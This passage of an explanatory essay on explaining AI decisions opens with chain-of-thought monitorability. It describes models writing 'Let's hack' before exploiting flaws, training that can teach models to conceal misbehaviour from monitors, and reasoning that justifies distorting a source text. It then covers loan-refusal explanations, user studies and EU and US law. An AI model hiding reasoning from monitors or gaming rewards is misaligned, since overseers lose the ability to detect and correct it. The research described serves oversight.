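OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also supports reading a model's reasoning. It measures *monitorability*, or how well an observer can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In almost every test, observers who saw the reasoning did much better than those who saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was more informative. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match the performance of a large one that reasons briefly, and can be easier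 to monitor, but it uses more computation.

OpenAI also asked models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done something "sketchy". This helped, but mainly because the new reasoning that the models wrote before replying revealed more than the replies alone.

### How training shapes the text

If developers reward only the final answer, training favours any reasoning that leads to good answers, even if it contains things they would penalise in an answer. Korbak and colleagues report that models about to exploit a flaw often write something like "Let's hack". But such training does not require the reasoning to stay readable, and in earlier research it made some models drift away from normal English. OpenAI found little change in monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, though it cautions that much larger runs could reduce it.

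Rewarding how the reasoning looks is riskier. Suppose the pizza shop's software loses points whenever its reasoning mentions marking an order as delivered too early. It can avoid the penalty equally well by marking orders on time or by marking them early without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues do not rule out such training, because it could also teach models to reason more safely, but they want developers to measure how it affects monitorability.

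The obvious precaution is to hide the reasoning from the people and models that grade the answers, but graders can still see it by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agrees with its analysis. Even when graders see only the answers, training the answers to look harmless can change the reasoning too, because the same parameters produce both.

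A network that can do more steps internally needs to write fewer of them down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times, in GPT-6 Astra. Several safety experts were alarmed, less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and stresses the need for audits that go beyond reading the reasoning.

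### Altering the reasoning or the input

Someone who can edit a model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there can test whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Suppose a model writes out the school method for 36 + 59 before answering, and a tester changes "3 + 5 + 1 = 9" to "3 + 5 + 1 = 8". If the model now answers 85, it used the text. If it still answers 95, it may not have used the text, or it may have corrected the mistake. Replacing the whole text with three dots removes that ambiguity, because it leaves no mistake to correct.

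Studies differ on how a model's size affects its dependence on its written reasoning. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. Task difficulty may explain some of the difference, since a large model can do an easy task without written steps.

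An answer can depend on the written reasoning and still have a cause that the reasoning leaves out. If someone changed the cosine in Claude's reasoning from 0.8 to 0.6, the answer would probably change from 4 to 3. But the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion, and only a change to the input would reveal that.

Even a reader with no access to the network can test a model's explanations by changing the input, for example by asking opposite questions. If the model answers yes to both "Is flat A larger than flat B?" and "Is flat B larger than flat A?", at least one of its explanations is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found contradictions of this kind without planting any hints. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

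Comparing the reasoning with the original instruction also helps. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models had to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of one Claude model's reasoning texts, the model justified departing from the source, for example by calling it misinformation, and then distorted it. The reasoning looks responsible to anyone who does not know the task was to reproduce the source faithfully.

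*Position* (2026) describes a more targeted check, changing whatever was presented as decisive in the reasoning. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and its reasoning cites two missed payments. The bank can remove the missed payments and rerun the model several times, because its answers vary by chance. If the model still recommends refusal, the missed payments were not decisive. The bank should also change details not mentioned in the reasoning, such as the applicant's name. If a new name reliably turns the refusal into an approval, the reasoning omitted something that decided the case.

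## Judging whether an explanation is good enough for its purpose

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to the person who asked for it. The applicant, an auditor, an engineer looking for a fault and a scientist may all ask why a bank refused a loan, but they need different answers.

### One refusal, four explanations

The bank's log-odds formula gave a default probability of 0.5 for an applicant with two missed payments and two open loans. The bank refuses anyone above 0.2.

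The **applicant** wants to know how to get the loan. The bank could write to her: "Our records show two missed payments and two open loans. Closing both loans would not be enough. If you close one loan and apply again when one missed payment has dropped off your record, we will lend to you under our current rules."

The **auditor** wants to know whether the bank treats groups of people fairly, which no single case can show. Suppose the auditor looks at past borrowers with one missed payment and one open loan. The model gives them all a default probability of 0.18, but 18% of the men and only 9% of the women defaulted. The explanation the auditor needs is that the model overstates the risk that women in this group will default, and perhaps the risk for some women the bank refused. The applicant could not have learned this from her letter, and the formula doesn't use gender.

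The **engineer** follows the applicant's record through the software and finds that an import program counted one late payment twice. With the correct count, her probability would have been 0.27, and the bank would still have refused her. But for someone with one late payment and no loans, the same error would raise the probability from 0.12 to 0.27, and the bank would refuse a loan it should have granted. The engineer's explanation concerns the import program, since the formula worked as intended.

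The letter was faithful to the model, but the model was given the wrong number of missed payments, so the letter's advice is also wrong. The applicant missed only one payment and could qualify by closing one loan this week.

The **scientist** wants to know why people who miss payments go on to default. Perhaps an irregular income causes both. Oh and Jin argue that the model can only suggest such a hypothesis, and that the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The bank could test this one by moving the due date to the day after payday for randomly chosen borrowers. If these borrowers miss fewer payments but default just as often as the others, missed payments were a sign of trouble rather than a cause of default.

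### Three tests that need only the model

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with boosted trees that nobody can read. The trees happen to make the same decisions as the formula, but staff don't know that and explain refusals with the rule of thumb "We refuse people with two or more missed payments."

The easiest test is whether the explanation predicts outputs on unseen inputs. A tester applies the rule to applications that nobody used to write it and counts how often it matches the bank's decision. The tester then compares that count with a baseline. If the bank approves 80% of applications, always guessing "approved" is right 80% of the time, so a rule that is right 85% of the time explains little. The tester should also look at where the rule fails. Here it fails for every applicant the bank refuses despite fewer than two missed payments, such as people with one missed payment and two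 open loans.

An attribution such as "missed payments 1.5, open loans 0" can't be tested until somebody states what it predicts and names an input on which that prediction could turn out wrong.

The next test is whether **changing the cited cause changes the output**. If the tester sets the applicant's missed payments to zero, the model approves the loan, so the explanation passes for her. The same explanation seems to fail for someone with two missed payments and four open loans, because either is enough for a refusal. The tester has to change both together to see that they matter, as with the alarm that rings if either switch is on.

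The third test is whether the explanation **stays the same under harmless changes**. The tester reruns the explanation software with another random seed, or corrects a typing error in the applicant's street name, and checks that neither the decision nor the explanation changes.

A more demanding test replaces the model with another of similar accuracy. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes data. The models' predictions matched 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. On records of German borrowers, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression.

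Stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is good. "Your application did not meet our criteria" never changes, but it doesn't tell applicants why they were rejected. Some saliency maps stayed the same even after researchers randomised the network's parameters, so those maps did not depend on what the network had learned.

### Whether people can use an explanation to spot errors

The last test requires human participants. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear regression. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and, for nearly all the flats, the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied, with either two or eight input variables and with its coefficients either shown or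 hidden.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for a flat's price, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. One flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for this flat was far too high.

People who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box followed theirs, although participants would have done better on average by copying the model. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's price less than those who did not.

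The second experiment, with prices scaled down to a typical American level, gave the same results. In the third, participants priced all the flats before they were told about the model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting it. The fourth tested a possible reason for the earlier effect by warning some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients again made people correct the model less if they weren't warned, but made no significant difference if they were. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had kept people from noticing how odd the flat was.

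The participants were members of the public, and the experiments covered one kind of model and one task, so trained loan officers might do better. Coefficients can still help people find errors. The researchers chose the odd flats by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and an engineer looking for inputs that break a model can do the same. A loan officer with forty applications to review may benefit more from a warning that a case is unusual, and from having to write down an estimate before seeing the model's.

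In another user study, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people tried to tell which model was more accurate. The simplest explanation method worked best, but the study found no evidence that the number of input variables shown made a difference. A bank's own staff may respond differently. The bank can check this with little effort by planting a few known errors among real applications and counting how many the staff catch with and without the explanation.

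### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations produced after the fact by methods such as LIME and SHAP are unsuitable in adversarial contexts, where the person explaining a model doesn't want its faults found. An example is a bank explaining a refusal to someone who might sue. In cooperative contexts, such as an engineer explaining a model to colleagues, the explainer wants the listeners to find faults.

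The bank can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison group and, among models of similar accuracy, the model itself, so it does not have to lie or rig its software as in the experiments with hidden racist models. For each person in the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations of a black box's decision. All of them were true, so the bank could pick whichever was hardest to contest. If the applicant suspects that counting open loans disadvantages young people, the bank can compare her with its average applicant and truthfully report that her loans contributed nothing.

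People who expect to deal with each other again have some protection against false reasons, because anyone caught giving them loses the other's trust. But most refused applicants ask a bank for reasons only once.

An outside examiner could check whether the bank's explanations match its model only if she could run the model on inputs of her choice. Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then test the decisions for discrimination directly and would no longer need the explanations. Even with the source code and training data, she could not determine which of several consistent explanations was correct, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation.

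That argument is strong for examiners but weaker for applicants, who cannot run the model. A counterfactual the bank picks still gives the applicant something she can hold the bank to, particularly if the bank promises in writing to lend once she meets the conditions. But it does not help her find out whether the refusal was fair, and for that she needs an examiner who does not work for the bank.

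### What the law requires

**Automated decisions in the EU.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Nobody knew exactly what that required when Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

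A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, such a customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the assessor used and how. The assessor must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and handing over an algorithm is not enough.

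By this standard, the bank could not meet its duty by sending the refused applicant its log-odds formula, even though that explanation is as faithful as possible. The letter listing her two missed payments and two open loans comes closer. It would also let her spot the mistake if she had missed only one payment. The Court adds that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far different data would have changed the result, but it does not require this in every case.

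A formula may still be part of an adequate explanation. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, reports that the Administrative Court of Vienna regarded the formula behind the score as part of the minimum the customer should receive. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

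Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the system's output, but not necessarily on that alone, so a bank can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee sign each refusal.

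It is less clear when people can start using this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains, and the 2026 amendment did not change Article 86. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that legislators postponed other articles by name, but not Article 86. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request about a fully automated refusal.

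*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) includes a transitional rule that exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. This exemption may matter for longer than the postponement. Read literally, it covers Article 86, so a private lender that keeps its old scoring system might never owe anyone an explanation under that article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

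**Credit refusals in the United States.** The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B and its official commentary, as of the start of 2025, give the details. The lender must name the principal reasons for the refusal, and telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the US rules require less explanation than the Court of Justice does.

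The commentary accepts more than one way to pick the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just qualified. Suppose that all applicants average half a missed payment and two open loans, while those who just qualified average one missed payment and one open loan. The refused woman is worse than the average applicant only on missed payments, but worse than those who just qualified on both factors. The lender could therefore lawfully send her either of two letters about the same decision.

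### Relying on tests instead of explanations

Some philosophers think that these efforts are often misdirected. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They had good evidence that it worked, and a patient would gain nothing from a less effective drug with a better-understood mechanism. London therefore thinks it is more important for developers to show that a medical system is accurate and reliable for a particular use than to explain it.

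Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want explanations as a means to some other end, such as detecting discrimination, and can often achieve that end more directly. The auditor, for example, found the problem by counting defaults among men and women.

Durán and Jongsma would trust any process that usually yields trustworthy results, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. Doboszewski and Elder compare this to the way scientists trust instruments such as microscopes.

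One reply is that tests support trust only under the conditions they covered. Doboszewski and Elder accept this when they describe a tool as reliable within a specified range of conditions. Even within that range, the evidence is limited. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would get all 300 right only about 5% of the time. But a bank with 100,000 applicants could still make hundreds of mistakes. And if the bank tested the model in years of low unemployment, the result may not hold in a recession. An explanation can reveal such problems in advance, as the readable asthma rule did.

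The other reply is that people are owed reasons, however reliable the system is. A low error rate means the bank makes few mistakes, but it does not help an applicant find out whether her refusal was one of them. The woman whose late payment was counted twice needs to see the data to correct the error. Bordt and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who holds that data protection requires a *justification* of the decision more than an account of how the system arrived at it. The bank refuses people above 0.2 because it treats a default as four times as costly as a wrongful refusal. Testing the system's accuracy cannot show whether that ratio is acceptable, so the bank has to defend it.

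This reply is harder to apply to medicine. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, whereas a rejected applicant is in a dispute with the bank. London's argument is therefore strongest where both sides want the same result and can soon see whether they got it.

### Whether people are any less opaque

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), object that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer who refuses an applicant can't report what happened in her brain. She gives reasons, such as missed payments, and other people accept them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that if such reasons are enough from a person, they should be enough from a machine, and that demanding a full account of a network's inner workings is a double standard.

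The comparison is fair for inner workings, since none of the four people asking about the refusal needs to know every multiplication in the network. It is less convincing as a defence of the reasons that current systems give. A manager can question an officer about her reasons, compare them with her other decisions and hold her responsible if they are false. A language model's stated reasons may come from imitating human explanations, as when Claude described carrying the 1.

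Scale also matters, because a flawed model may decide tens of thousands of cases in the same way, while a prejudiced officer affects only the people who come to her desk. But a bank can rerun an application through a model in seconds with only the name changed, and it can't do the same test on an officer, who would remember the first application. It seems reasonable to ask more of machines where they are so much easier to check, even if people would fail the same check.

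### What to do when no explanation passes

If an explanation fails the tests that matter for its purpose, the bank can try a readable model. It may lose little or no accuracy on tabular data, and a refused applicant can check a scoring table by hand. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate in a dispute, but they knew of no research testing this. The experiments with New York flats are also a reason to test the model with the staff who will use it.

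If the readable models are much worse, the bank can narrow the use of the opaque one. It could let the opaque model approve loans but never refuse them, and pass all other applications to an officer, who can give her own reasons for each decision. This helps only if the officer really decides. If she sees the model's score before she opens the file, she may look for reasons to agree with it, so the bank should have her record a judgement first. It should also send her any application unlike those in the tests, such as one from a person who has just moved from abroad. The bank still has to check the automatic approvals, because loans that people can't repay harm the borrowers as well as the bank.

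This isn't possible in some uses. A court, for example, can't check its scores for the defendants it keeps in custody. If a defendant can't examine the reasons either, neither tests nor explanations protect him, and the court should not use the system. Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about any case where society is unwilling to leave discretion to whoever runs a black box. A judge deciding without the score may do worse, but the defendant's lawyer can question the judge's reasons and appeal against them.
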